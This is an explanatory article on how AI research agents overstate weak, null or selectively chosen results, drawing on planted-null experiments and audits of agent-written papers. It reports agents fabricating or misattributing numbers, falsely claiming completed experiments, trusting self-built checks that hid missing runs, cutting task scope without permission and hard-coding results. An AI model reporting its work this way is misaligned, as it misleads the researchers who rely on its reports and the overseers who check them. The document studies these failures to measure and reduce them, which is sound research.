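# Why AI research agents overstate weak findings, and whether debate, explicit verdicts and number tracing reduce it

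## What it means to overstate a weak finding

An AI research agent is a language model that plans experiments, runs code and writes up the results with little or no human help. Some agents handle a single stage of that work, while others start from a topic and produce a full manuscript. These manuscripts often present small or uncertain results from real experiments as discoveries. An agent overstates a finding when it draws a conclusion stronger or broader than the recorded results support, even if every number is real.

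Someone who has only the paper can rarely tell whether it overstates a weak finding. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 working research systems in *Autonomous Research Agents*. Code was available for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider would need to reproduce a run. The survey also lists ways a finished manuscript can fall short of a discovery, including a hallucinated citation, a weak baseline and a result picked afterwards from many attempts. A check for invented numbers will miss the last two, because neither makes any number in the paper false.

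### From question to paper

Agents that carry out the whole research process follow roughly the same order. The agent searches the literature and forms a hypothesis. It designs an experiment by choosing the data, the metric, the number of repetitions and the baseline (the existing method that the new one has to beat). It writes code and runs it, fixing and rerunning it after any crash. Then it analyses the results, decides whether to carry on, and drafts the paper. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into 23 stages but keeps the same order. In single-agent analysis, the same model produces the results and decides what they show, within one continuous process.

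In an invented example, an agent proposes a new way to train a classifier and predicts that it will raise accuracy. The agent trains the classifier three times with the new method and three times with the baseline, using three random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. On average, the new method beats the baseline by 0.4 percentage points. The three differences are −0.5, +0.4 and +1.3, with a standard deviation of 0.9.

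A conclusion can go beyond this evidence well before the agent starts writing. If the agent tuned its own method carefully and left the baseline at default settings, the 0.4 may only measure the tuning. The runs can also differ from the plan. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of open research problems set by scientists, describes an agent running Claude Fable 5 that planned to test four families of functions at two settings each. Its launch script covered those families at only one setting. The agent then built its completion check from the same script, so the check returned 41 runs out of 41 even though four planned experiments had never started.

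Repeating experiments can also lead an agent to overstate a weak finding. In AutoResearchClaw, a weak result can send the agent back to adjust the experiment, up to ten times, whereas a result that seems to support the hypothesis lets it move on. This rule makes the loop more likely to stop on a lucky run than on an unlucky one. Misread results also accumulate within a run. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), a study of the logs of 119 agent runs, found that agents treated experiments as improvements when they had not beaten the run's best result so far, and then built later experiments on them. When such an agent drafts its paper, it takes the mistaken improvement as given.

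A finding can also become overstated during drafting, because the spread of 0.9 is easy to leave out of an abstract. AutoResearchClaw's prompts include a reusable block of "anti-hedging rules", which may well improve the prose but could also remove hedges that a weak result needs.

### What three runs can show

The effect size is how large the difference is, here 0.4 points, or 0.44 of the spread. It doesn't show whether chance produced the difference, so a researcher also compares the average difference with its standard error, which is the spread divided by the square root of the number of runs (0.9/√3, or about 0.52). The average is 0.77 standard errors from zero, which for three runs gives a p-value of about 0.52 in a standard t-test. If the two methods were equally good, about half of all such experiments would give a difference at least this large relative to its spread. The 95% confidence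 interval, roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data, runs from −1.8 to +2.6 points.

The significance level, usually 5%, is the p-value below which the researcher has agreed in advance to report an effect. If there is only one test and its assumptions hold, this level sets the false-positive rate, which is the share of cases with no real effect in which the researcher reports one. The detection rate, or power, is the share of cases with a real effect in which the researcher reports one. Suppose the new method really is 0.4 points better and the true spread is 0.9. Three seeds would then give a significant result about 8% of the time, hardly more than the 5% expected from a method with no real effect. Raising the detection rate to 80% would take a little over 40 seeds.

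An agent's detection rate and false-positive rate are informative only together. Liu (2026) makes this point in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, about agents that search financial data for predictors. A procedure can detect more true signals by accepting weaker evidence, but it will also report more false positives. An agent that never reports anything has a false-positive rate of zero but also detects no true signals. If an agent isn't given a significance level, it applies its own standard, and both rates stay unknown until someone tests it on data for which the right answer is already known.

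By the t-test, the example is a null result, meaning the experiment found no effect distinguishable from chance. "Weak result" is a looser term for an effect that is small, uncertain, or present in only a few of the conditions tried, and it also fits the 0.4. Neither label means that the effect is absent. The interval reaches 2.6 points, which would be a respectable gain, so "the method does not help" overstates the result, as does "the method helps". Agents also mistake a null result for proof that there is no effect. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) asked researchers to review agents' attempts at topics from the researchers' own papers. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called it "a huge leap" for an agent to conclude that no usable signals existed inside a model after testing only a few without success.

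Differences of a few points are often noise in AI research. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at a standard set of software tasks. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run they picked, and they warn that published improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise. To guard against this, the agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) reruns its best configurations on fresh seeds and promotes one only if it beats the baseline by at least two noise units, where one unit is the baseline's own variation across seeds. If that unit were 0.9, the invented method's gain would be 0.44 units, well below the two required.

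### Why the number of analyses matters

All of this assumes a single test. When there is no real effect, one test at the 5% level comes out negative 95% of the time. Ten independent tests all come out negative with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. With twenty tests it is 64%. Liu's simulations gave a similar rate for less tidy data. The best of eight candidate predictors passed the 5% test in 39% of simulated series with no signal, compared with 34% by the formula for eight independent tests.

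The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests, each is held to 0.5%, which brings the chance of any false finding back to about 5%. Holm's method, which Liu uses, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. Both methods lower the detection rate, and both require the true number of tests. If an agent ran ten tests and mentions only one, the reader cannot make the correction.

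Agents can run extra analyses with very little effort, and the choices among them need not look suspicious. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same American health survey and told both to use defensible methods. They asked one for evidence that higher vitamin D goes with less depression and the other for evidence of no correlation, and each produced the result requested. The first agent found a highly significant but tiny link, in which 10 nmol/L more vitamin D in the blood went with a score 0.045 points lower on a 27-point depression questionnaire (p = 0.0006). The second agent's estimate, converted to the same scale, was +0.005 points, with an interval from −0.050 to +0.060.

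The second interval contains the first agent's estimate, so the two analyses conflict less than the headlines "vitamin D protects against depression" and "vitamin D has no connection with depression" would suggest. Each headline would overstate its analysis. Because Fa and Culjak asked for the opposing answers, the demonstration shows that an agent can steer an analysis toward a chosen conclusion, but not how often agents do so unasked.

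### One result, four faults

Suppose the agent in the invented case repeats the comparison on nine more datasets because the first difference was only 0.4 points. On one of them, dataset G, the difference happens to be 1.6 points, with a p-value of 0.04. The agent could now write any of the following.

| Version | Sentence in the paper | What the agent's files contain |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | "The new method scored 0.4 points higher on average over three seeds (spread 0.9), which is within noise. Of ten datasets, one gave p < 0.05, about what chance would produce." | All of it |
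| Overstated | "The new method consistently outperforms the baseline, by 0.4 points." | The 0.4 is real, but the baseline won on one seed of three |
| Selective | "On dataset G the new method improves accuracy by 1.6 points (p = 0.04)." | The result is real, and so are nine others that the paper omits |
| Misattributed | "Averaged over three seeds, the new method gains 1.3 points." | 1.3 is the difference on the best single seed |
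| Fabricated | "Over ten seeds the new method gains 2.1 points (p < 0.01)." | Three seeds, and no 2.1 anywhere |

The word "consistently" makes the overstated version too strong. A claim can also be too broad. For example, "improves image classifiers" would cover models and data that the agent never tried. Selective reporting is harder to detect from the text alone. The sentence about dataset G would be a fair report if the agent had chosen G beforehand and run nothing else, but it is misleading because it leaves out the other nine datasets.

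Misattribution means reporting a real number as the result of a different experiment, metric or run. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced numbers in agent-written papers back to the agents' files and found several recurring forms of it. One paper credited its proposed method with a fidelity of 0.9992 that came from the baseline run. Another reported a single seed's error as the mean over three seeds. In a third case, the only match for a reported overhead factor of 1.57 was a log line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds, though the match may be a coincidence.

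Fabrication means reporting a number or an experiment that was never produced. A missing file is not conclusive proof of it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that an agent may have computed a value and never saved it, or copied it from earlier literature, so they label such numbers "not found". They also argue for detection and sanctions when results are invented, and for better record-keeping when they are misattributed.

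### Judges, ablations and three remedies

Many measurements of these faults rely on an LLM judge, a large language model that grades another system's work against a written rubric. *Into the Unknown* used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which read each paper together with the code and logs and answered narrow questions, such as whether the reported values trace to recorded outputs. It graded every submission four times, and a criterion counted as passed only if at least three of the four gradings agreed. Repeated grading makes a judge's results more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, built on Claude Opus 5.5, regrade 30 of the submissions with the same rubric, it passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge had passed 6. A pass rate from one judge is therefore better evidence of which agents do worse than of how many papers are sound.

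An ablation is a test that removes one part of a system to see what that part contributed. If the invented training method has two components, the agent can remove one, retrain, and attribute any fall in accuracy to its absence. Developers of research agents test their own designs the same way, switching off a mechanism and rerunning the agent on the same topics. But an ablation still compares noisy runs, so a drop of 0.4 with a spread of 0.9 would be no more informative than the original gain was.

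Liu and colleagues built three remedies into AutoResearchClaw, and other groups have tried versions of each.

In multi-agent debate, several model instances with different roles criticise a claim before a final instance sums up. An instance in the role of sceptic could challenge the word "consistently" by pointing to a seed on which the baseline won, so debate mainly targets overstatement. It could also expose selective reporting, but only if the instances see all ten datasets.

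A per-hypothesis verdict is a required statement of whether each hypothesis is supported, refuted or inconclusive, with the evidence for that verdict. The right verdict for the invented method is "inconclusive", and stating it leaves less room for an overstated summary. The requirement also makes it harder for an agent to silently drop a failed hypothesis. However, an agent can still meet the requirement if it invents its hypothesis about dataset G after seeing the result.

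A result registry is a stored list of every value the experiments produced. A person or program checks the paper's numbers against this list. The check should catch the fabricated 2.1. The misattributed 1.3 is in the files, so the check catches it only if the registry also records each number's provenance, meaning the run, metric and condition it came from. The overstated 0.4 and the selective 1.6 would pass even then, because both are real numbers attached to the right experiments.

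## Experiments on data with no effect: how often agents report one

Researchers can rarely measure an agent's false-positive rate on real data, because they don't know the true answer. Liu instead generated 350 artificial histories of monthly returns on a financial asset, 110 of which contain no pattern that could help forecast the next month. If an agent reports a successful forecasting model for one of those 110, that report is a false positive.

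### Simulated returns with and without a signal

Each history covers 700 months and has eight unnamed candidate predictors. In the other 240 histories, one of the eight has a real linear relation to the following month's return and explains 0.25%, 0.5% or 1% of its variance. Even the 1% signal is hard to detect. Over 700 months it produces an average t-statistic (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) of about √(700 × 0.01), or 2.6. A single test at the 5% level requires about 2.0, but a researcher who runs nine tests and corrects for them with Holm's method needs about 2.8 for the largest. A careful analyst should therefore find the 1% signal only about half the time.

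Liu asked each agent to build a forecasting model that it believed would beat a simple benchmark, the average of all past returns. The agent could make up to 40 calls to run code and log specifications. It then gave one of three verdicts: the model would beat the benchmark, it would not, or the data showed no predictability. Liu calls the first a positive conclusion. The instructions allowed a negative answer but set no minimum strength of evidence for a positive one.

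Three of the agents ran on commercial models (Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra from OpenAI). The fourth ran on Qwen3-32B, a small open-weight model. For comparison, Liu ran a conventional regression test on the same histories. It covered the eight predictors and the asset's own average return over the past year, with Holm's correction for the nine tests.

| | Positive conclusions with no signal (110 histories; 95% interval) | Positive conclusions with a 1% signal (80 histories) | Average stated chance of beating the benchmark, when positive | Positive conclusions whose model then beat it |
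|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% (25–43) | 74% | 59% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% (11–24) | 57% | 69% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% (35–53) | 84% | 66% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% (27–45) | 44% | 54% | 8% |
| Corrected regression test | 8% | 56% | – | – |

All four agents reported nonexistent effects more often than the corrected test did. The test's own false positive rate exceeded the intended 5%, perhaps partly by chance. In 80 of the null histories, which share the design of the histories with a signal, the best of the eight predictors looked significant before correction 51% of the time, compared with the 39% that Liu's larger simulation would suggest. Opus, Terra and Qwen3-32B reported an effect in 36 to 42% of these 80 histories, which is closer to the 51% an analyst would report by picking the best predictor without correction than to the corrected test's rate.

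The agents had not been told to work at the 5% level, so these rates measure how much evidence each agent required by its own standard, not whether it followed a rule. Terra's rate was almost three times Sol's. Naming a 5% level in the instructions cut the commercial agents' rates to 3% or less, but they also detected fewer real effects.

Because the experimenter knows the data contain no effect, nobody has to judge whether a conclusion was reasonable. But the data must be built carefully to make sure of this. In earlier experiments, Liu assembled the histories from the random shocks of a real stock-market factor, and some submitted models exploited stretches of returns that recurred. The main rates come from histories built with fresh random numbers, which have no such recurring stretches.

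The design is also narrow. Liu's agents answered one question with one of three verdicts, whereas an agent doing open-ended research picks its own question, decides when to stop, and can hedge in prose. The rates also don't give the share of an agent's positive conclusions that are false, because that depends on how many of its hypotheses are true. For an agent with Opus's two rates, 34% and 74%, about 31% of positive conclusions would be false if half of its hypotheses were true, and about 81% if only one in ten were.

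### Detection at equal false-positive rates

Opus and Terra found the 1% signal more often than the regression test did, but this may only be because they accepted weaker evidence. To check, Liu loosened the regression test until it produced as many false positives as each agent did, and then compared detection rates.

To match Opus, Liu raised the test's significance level until it rejected in 36% of null histories, which was Opus's own rate in the 80 null histories that match the signal design. On newly simulated data, the loosened test detected about 84% of the 1% signals, 10 points more than Opus. The test also led by 10 points when matched to Sol and by 3 when matched to Terra. Liu then repeated the matching on the histories the agents had actually analysed. There, Opus was 6 points ahead of the test and Terra 11 points ahead, while Sol was 1 point behind.

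All six confidence intervals include zero, so the apparent advantage in detection disappears once the false-positive rates match. There could still be a modest real difference in either direction. For example, the interval for Terra's 11-point difference runs from −2 to 24. Qwen3-32B was clearly worse than the test, by 42 points with one method and 26 with the other. It drew a positive conclusion in 40% of the 80 matching null histories and 44% of the histories with the strongest signal, so its verdict carried almost no information about the data.

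The comparison favours the regression test in one respect, because the only true effect is a straight-line relation with one of the listed predictors, which is exactly what the test is designed to detect. An agent gains little here from being able to build elaborate models, and might do better on data with a more complicated structure.

### Stated probabilities and repeated runs

Each agent also stated a probability that its model would beat the benchmark over the next 360 months, which it could not see. When the agents drew positive conclusions, these probabilities averaged 54 to 69%, but the models beat the benchmark in only 8 to 48% of those cases.

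False positives explain only part of this gap. A model built on a real but weak predictor can still lose over 360 months through bad luck, although a well-calibrated agent would have allowed for that. Liu also counts runs without a usable forecast as losses, and reports that the results depend on this choice.

The probabilities also did little to help a reader sort the better claims from the worse ones. In all 3,990 runs of the commercial agents in the main and earlier experiments, the agent drew a positive conclusion exactly when its stated probability was 50% or more. When Liu tried to predict which models would win, adding the probability to the verdict improved the Brier score, the average squared error of a probability forecast, by at most 0.005. This gain is tiny, since someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

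The errors matter to a forecaster who uses the agent's model when the agent reports a signal and the historical average otherwise. With a 1% signal in the data, this strategy reduced squared forecast error by 0.16 to 0.17% for the commercial agents, compared with 0.23% for a strategy that followed the regression test. In the matching histories without a signal, following any of the four agents gave worse forecasts than always using the historical average.

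The verdict also depends on which run the reader sees. Liu had the agents analyse 40 of the histories three times each. Two runs of the same agent on the same data disagreed 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. Qwen3-32B gave three matching verdicts in 9 of 20 histories without a signal and in 3 of 20 with one. Three coin tosses all match a quarter of the time, so Qwen3-32B's verdicts on the histories with a signal were no more consistent than chance.

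*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) treats an AI analyst as a randomised test for this reason. The analyst's false-positive rate depends on chance variation between runs as well as in the data, and a single update to the system can change the rate substantially. Liu's rates therefore apply to the particular versions of the agents tested. OpenAI supplies Sol and Terra under undated names, so they could have changed during the study, but a second round on the null histories gave similar rates (20% and 41%, compared with 16% and 44% in the first).

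### Many agents, one dataset

Human researchers also reach different conclusions from the same data. In a 2018 study, 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) repeated the exercise with AI agents on the same football data, a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American election surveys. For each dataset, every agent received the same hypothesis and the same quantity to estimate.

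Agents running on four models, two from Anthropic and two from the Qwen family, produced 4,946 analyses. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each analysis and rejected a third for faults such as invented results or an estimate of the wrong quantity. The remaining 3,303 analyses still reached opposite verdicts. In the election surveys, the estimated effect of watching television news ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as which other variables the agent controlled for and how it combined survey years.

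Bertran and colleagues also told some agents to doubt the hypothesis and others to pursue supporting evidence by any route. The share of "supported" verdicts differed between these two groups by 34 percentage points on the surveys and 66 on the programming trial. The second instruction encouraged a search for favourable analyses, so these figures show how far a user can push the result. Telling an agent only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect. The agents also disagreed less when they had less to decide. When they were given one human team's documented method for the football data, their estimates clustered around that team's own.

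Agents given the same instructions can still reach opposite answers. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. One of their six questions was whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year, while sixty counted shares and found a decline of nearly 5%. Both answers are correct, because the fund's price roughly doubled over the period. A paper that reported simply that "trading volume rose" or "trading volume fell" would overstate the finding, even if all its numbers were accurate.

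The agents mostly agreed when the question defined the measure. All 150 found that the gap between buying and selling prices had narrowed, and the middle half of their estimates fell within a range of 0.43 percentage points a year. But when asked whether the market had become more efficient, all 50 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 chose one statistical measure, while 87 of the 100 running Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a different one. Agreement among copies of one model may therefore reflect a shared tendency more than strong evidence.

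After two AI reviewers had commented on each report, 44% of the agents changed an estimate by more than half a percentage point a year, but the overall spread of estimates hardly changed. Gao and Xiao then showed every agent the five highest-rated reports, which narrowed the spread on several questions, apparently through imitation. On trading volume, where the five reports disagreed, 78 of the 90 agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a pilot with the same design and also attributes the convergence to imitation.

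*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) proposes a measure of this kind of luck, called the m-value. It is the probability that a plausible way of analysing the data would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one, and researchers can estimate it by running many agents and logging what each one did. A p-value accounts for chance in the sample but not for the choice of analysis, which can have a large effect on the result. In four fields, from political science to biology, changing only the agents' persona led them to report divergent and often opposing conclusions from identical data.

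### Planted null effects outside finance

Disagreement alone does not show which analyses are wrong. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, therefore removed the effects from eleven real datasets by shuffling every column independently, which breaks all relations between the columns. They ran an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex 100 times on each shuffled dataset and 100 times on each original. In each run, the agent answered a research question on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

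The agent sometimes gave a strong yes on the shuffled data. In some of these analyses it had misunderstood statistical significance, and in others it had run several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. On the original data, its answers to five of the eleven questions were reliably positive and clearly different from its answers on the shuffled data. Its answers to five others averaged below 50. Its answers to the remaining question, about student–teacher ratios, averaged 55.8 but overlapped too much with those on the shuffled data to count as evidence. Yet a user who ran the agent only once could have received a yes to any of the eleven questions.

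As in Liu's experiment, stated confidence was a poor guide. Rewolinski and colleagues had a second agent review each analysis and estimate how often repeating it would give a more positive answer. The correlation between these estimates and the actual frequencies was 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data, where a warning would have been most useful.

Randomised experiments gave a much lower error rate. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu et al., 2026) used records from real databases and randomly assigned a treatment that had no effect. Eleven language models each analysed 240 such experiments. A model had ten rounds to change which background information it adjusted for, saw the estimated effect each time, and chose which analysis to report. The reported 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 11.1% of cases, against an expected 5%.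 The rate was 7.5% for each model's first analysis, chosen before it saw any results, so trying further analyses added 3.6 percentage points.

The difference from Liu's 16 to 44% is probably due more to the task than to the models. The randomised experiments had only one treatment to test and set the standard of evidence at a conventional 95% interval. Ten adjusted estimates of the same treatment effect tend to be similar, so each extra estimate adds little to the chance of a false positive. Liu's agents had eight predictors to test, which gave them eight largely separate chances of a false positive, and they set their own standard of evidence.

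A fixed significance level also helps little if the agent picks an unsuitable test. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 425 hypothesis-testing tasks from economics, biology and medicine, each with a preset significance level. In one, an agent running GPT-5.4 had to decide whether the number of mutations in a tumour is associated with the purity of the sample. It noticed a few extreme values but used linear regression anyway, and reported a highly significant association that those values had created. A rank-based test, which extreme values affect far less, found no significant association.

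Some evidence suggests that agents do not always favour reporting an effect. In *BioDSA-1K* (2025), a benchmark of biomedical analyses, agents missed real findings more often than they reported false ones. On biomarker studies, an agent running the older GPT-4o had a miss rate of 16.4% and a false-positive rate of 9.0%, though 9% is not especially low. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises a 2026 study in which Asher and colleagues gave two coding agents four published political-science datasets with null or near-null results. The agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary instructions.

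Balani and Panda removed the analysis from the task by giving a model a finished summary of results and asking for a balanced description, 30 times for each of several summaries. An LLM judge found that the model never misstated a null result from a study with adequate data, and only once misstated one from a study too small to settle the question. A model can evidently describe a null result correctly when it is given the statistics. Many of the false positives in the other experiments therefore probably arise earlier, while the agent is choosing what to test and which result to keep.

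## Audits of finished papers and working records

An audit covers a complete research project. A person or an LLM judge compares the finished paper with the agent's code, logs and result files. The auditor can check whether the agent did the work the paper describes and got the results it reports, but usually can't tell whether the paper's conclusion is true. Experiments with planted null effects can show that an agent reported an effect that isn't there, but only on narrow questions where the researcher controls the data.

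The first audits found a lot of fabrication. Chen and colleagues (2025) built *MLR-Bench*, a set of 201 open-ended machine learning tasks, and found fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the coding-agent runs they inspected. In the same year, Beel, Kan and Baumgart evaluated the AI Scientist, an early paper-writing system from the company Sakana AI. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that this evaluation found made-up numbers and experiments that did not support the stated conclusions. Audits of newer agents have found a different mix of faults and very large differences between agents.

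### Fifteen open problems, 135 papers

Lee and colleagues built their benchmark *Into the Unknown* from 15 unsolved problems. Ten scientists, most with ties to US Department of Energy laboratories, proposed the problems as unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed what a successful follow-up would have to show. About half are exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. Most of the others require a method that beats an existing one.

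Nine agents attempted all 15 problems. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions, including a rule that every number in the new paper must trace to a log entry. The agents had no time limit, and Lee and colleagues restarted any that stopped early, up to five times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then judged each submission on integrity, completeness, and whether it met the scientist's standard. None of the 135 submissions passed all three, and 114 failed on integrity.

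The table shows how many of each agent's 15 papers had the faults most relevant to overstating. A paper can appear in several columns.

| Model | Papers passing on integrity | Integrity criteria met | Paper and code differ | Numbers contradict the evidence | False claims of completed work | Misleading comparisons or conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
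| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 15 | 13 | 9 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 12 | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 15 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 64.7% | 13 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 14 | 14 | 12 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| All nine | 21 | – | 90 | 85 | 68 | 21 |

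The judge found misleading comparisons or conclusions, the problem closest to overstatement, in only 21 papers. Papers misdescribed the work itself far more often. Outright cheating was rare, and two submissions contained hard-coded results (values typed into the code and presented as computed).

Many of the misdescriptions are small. Alfaqeeh and colleagues read the judge's written reasons and found, for example, one paper that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another that reported ten seeds when the agent had run nine. Neither error would change a reader's view of the science much, but errors like these make the evidence look slightly stronger than it is, so some of the 68 false claims of completed work also overstate the findings.

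The count of 21 is probably too low, partly because the scientists had fixed many of the targets in advance. An agent that sets its own target can pick an easier one after seeing the results, but these agents had less room to describe a poor result as a good one. For example, on a problem about choosing measurements efficiently, a result could count as the strongest outcome only if the new method matched two existing methods with at most half the measurements, on at least four of five test functions.

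Selective reporting is also hard to find when the records are incomplete. The tasks required files such as a timestamped plan written before the evaluation runs and a training log for every seed, but 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate versions of them. Without a dated plan, an auditor can't easily tell whether the agent chose a comparison before or after the evaluation runs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues calculate that the judge found a fault on only 5% of the criteria about selective reporting, compared with 52% of those about whether the paper matches the code. Incomplete records may explain some of that difference.

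A paper can also report a correct result and explain it wrongly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite Eulig's (2026) position paper, *Correct answer, wrong mechanism*, about agents that defend general claims their own data contradict. In the invented classifier example, the agent would do this if it credited the gain to one component after an ablation showed that removing that component made no difference. Every number in the paper could still match the logs.

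### What a failed integrity check means

Each submission is judged on about 18 integrity criteria and fails if it misses any one. An agent that met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all 18 in 15% of its papers (0.9^18). Claude Opus 5.5 met 90.4% of its criteria and passed on 4 of 15 papers, or 27%. Each of the 114 failed papers therefore has at least one fault that the judge considered serious enough to record. These faults range from a miscounted seed to experiments that were never run.

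Lowering the pass mark to 90% of the criteria helps only the three agents that were already ahead. GPT-6 Astra then passes on 13 of its 15 papers, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 pass on nine each. The other six agents still pass on none.

Newer models did much better than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5 met 59.5% of the integrity criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 90.4%, and the number of papers with misleading conclusions fell from three to zero. GPT-5.6 Sol had 6 passes and GPT-6 Astra had 11. Models from the same company ran in the same agent software, so the improvement probably comes from the models. However, Claude Opus 4.8 met slightly more criteria than its successor, Claude Opus 5.

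Comparisons between companies are harder to interpret because their agent software differs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that an automatic completion check failed to run much more often for some of the Claude-based agents. Running time does not seem to explain the differences. Papers that passed on integrity came from runs with a median length of 2.3 hours, compared with 9.2 hours for those that failed, but this association disappears once Alfaqeeh and colleagues account for the agent and the task.

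### How agents check their own work

Lee and colleagues also read the logs of 64 randomly chosen runs to see what went wrong. They found lenient self-verification in 58 of them, meaning the agent either treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement or accepted a result despite evidence against it.

The completion check that returned 41 runs out of 41 is an example. The agent had built the check from the launch script, so it could only confirm that the experiments in the script had finished. To find the four missing runs, the agent would have had to compare the results with its original plan. It kept trusting the check in later reviews, so repeated checking did not make it more likely to notice the gap.

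This behaviour can produce a false claim without the agent intending to mislead. An agent that trusts its checker will write that the experiments are complete, and a reader who sees "41/41" in the logs may believe it too. But we can't generally tell from the logs whether an agent made an honest mistake, and Lee and colleagues classify the runs by behaviour rather than intent.

In 21 of the 64 runs, the agent reduced the scope of the task without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison. Human researchers often do this too, and it is harmless if the paper discloses it. It leads to overstatement when the claim isn't narrowed to match the experiments.

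Lee and colleagues found the remaining behaviour, which they call insufficient backtracking, in 34 runs. The agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but wrote down the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing the problem. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol was developing a model of how atoms in metals interact. Its method beat the baseline when trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest, but did worse when fitted to the full dataset. After much more work, the agent acknowledged that the method also missed its data-efficiency target and performed worse on all three additional materials. It then wrote the paper around those results and reported the limitations.

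This is a failure for a scientist who wanted a working method, and the benchmark counts it as one. But the agent reported honestly that its result was disappointing. The 34 runs are therefore poor evidence of overstating, and some may be evidence against it. Pushing agents to persist until they meet the target could make overstating worse, because every further attempt is another chance of a lucky result.

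### How much depends on the judge

The official judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded all the submissions, including its own, which were the best. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, regrade 30 submissions. It passed 12 of them, while the official judge had passed 6. The two judges agreed on 22 submissions. Of the other eight, seven were passed only by Claude Opus 5.5 and one only by GPT-6 Astra.

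Neither pass count, 6 or 12 out of 30, can be used to estimate the pass rate for the whole benchmark, because Alfaqeeh and colleagues deliberately included up to two passing papers from each agent that had any. The comparison does show that changing the judge can double the number of passes. The two judges agreed on 81% of the individual integrity criteria, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance because most verdicts were passes. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

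Random variation may account for part of the gap. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could regrade 26 of the 30 submissions only once. When Lee and colleagues had each judge grade another set of 52 submissions four times, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same integrity verdict every time for 69% of them and GPT-6 Astra for 87%. Still, the share of criteria that Claude Opus 5.5 failed per submission was 5.4 percentage points lower on average (p = 0.014), so it does seem to be more lenient. Nobody has had human experts settle the disputed cases, so it is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra is too strict or Claude Opus 5.5 too generous.

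The ranking of the agents is more reliable than the pass rates. The table shows the average share of integrity criteria that each judge marked as failed, grouped by the agent's developer.

| Agents from | Submissions | Failed by GPT-6 Astra | Failed by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight developers | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

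Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, also rated OpenAI's agents as the most reliable, so their lead is unlikely to come from GPT-6 Astra favouring its own company's work. Claude was more lenient than GPT-6 Astra, most of all toward Anthropic's agents. This could be a sign of favouritism, but the difference between the groups of agents was not statistically significant in this small sample.

Lee and colleagues asked each original paper's author to review three of the agents' papers without saying which agent had written which. All 41 of these scientists' criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal matched the judge's verdict. The grading criteria covered 94% of the 133 major weaknesses the scientists listed, and the judge agreed with the scientists on 83% of those covered. This is good support for the verdicts on scientific success, but weaker support for those on integrity, because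 a reader who has only the paper is unlikely to notice a missing run or an altered setting.

### Agents that choose their own questions

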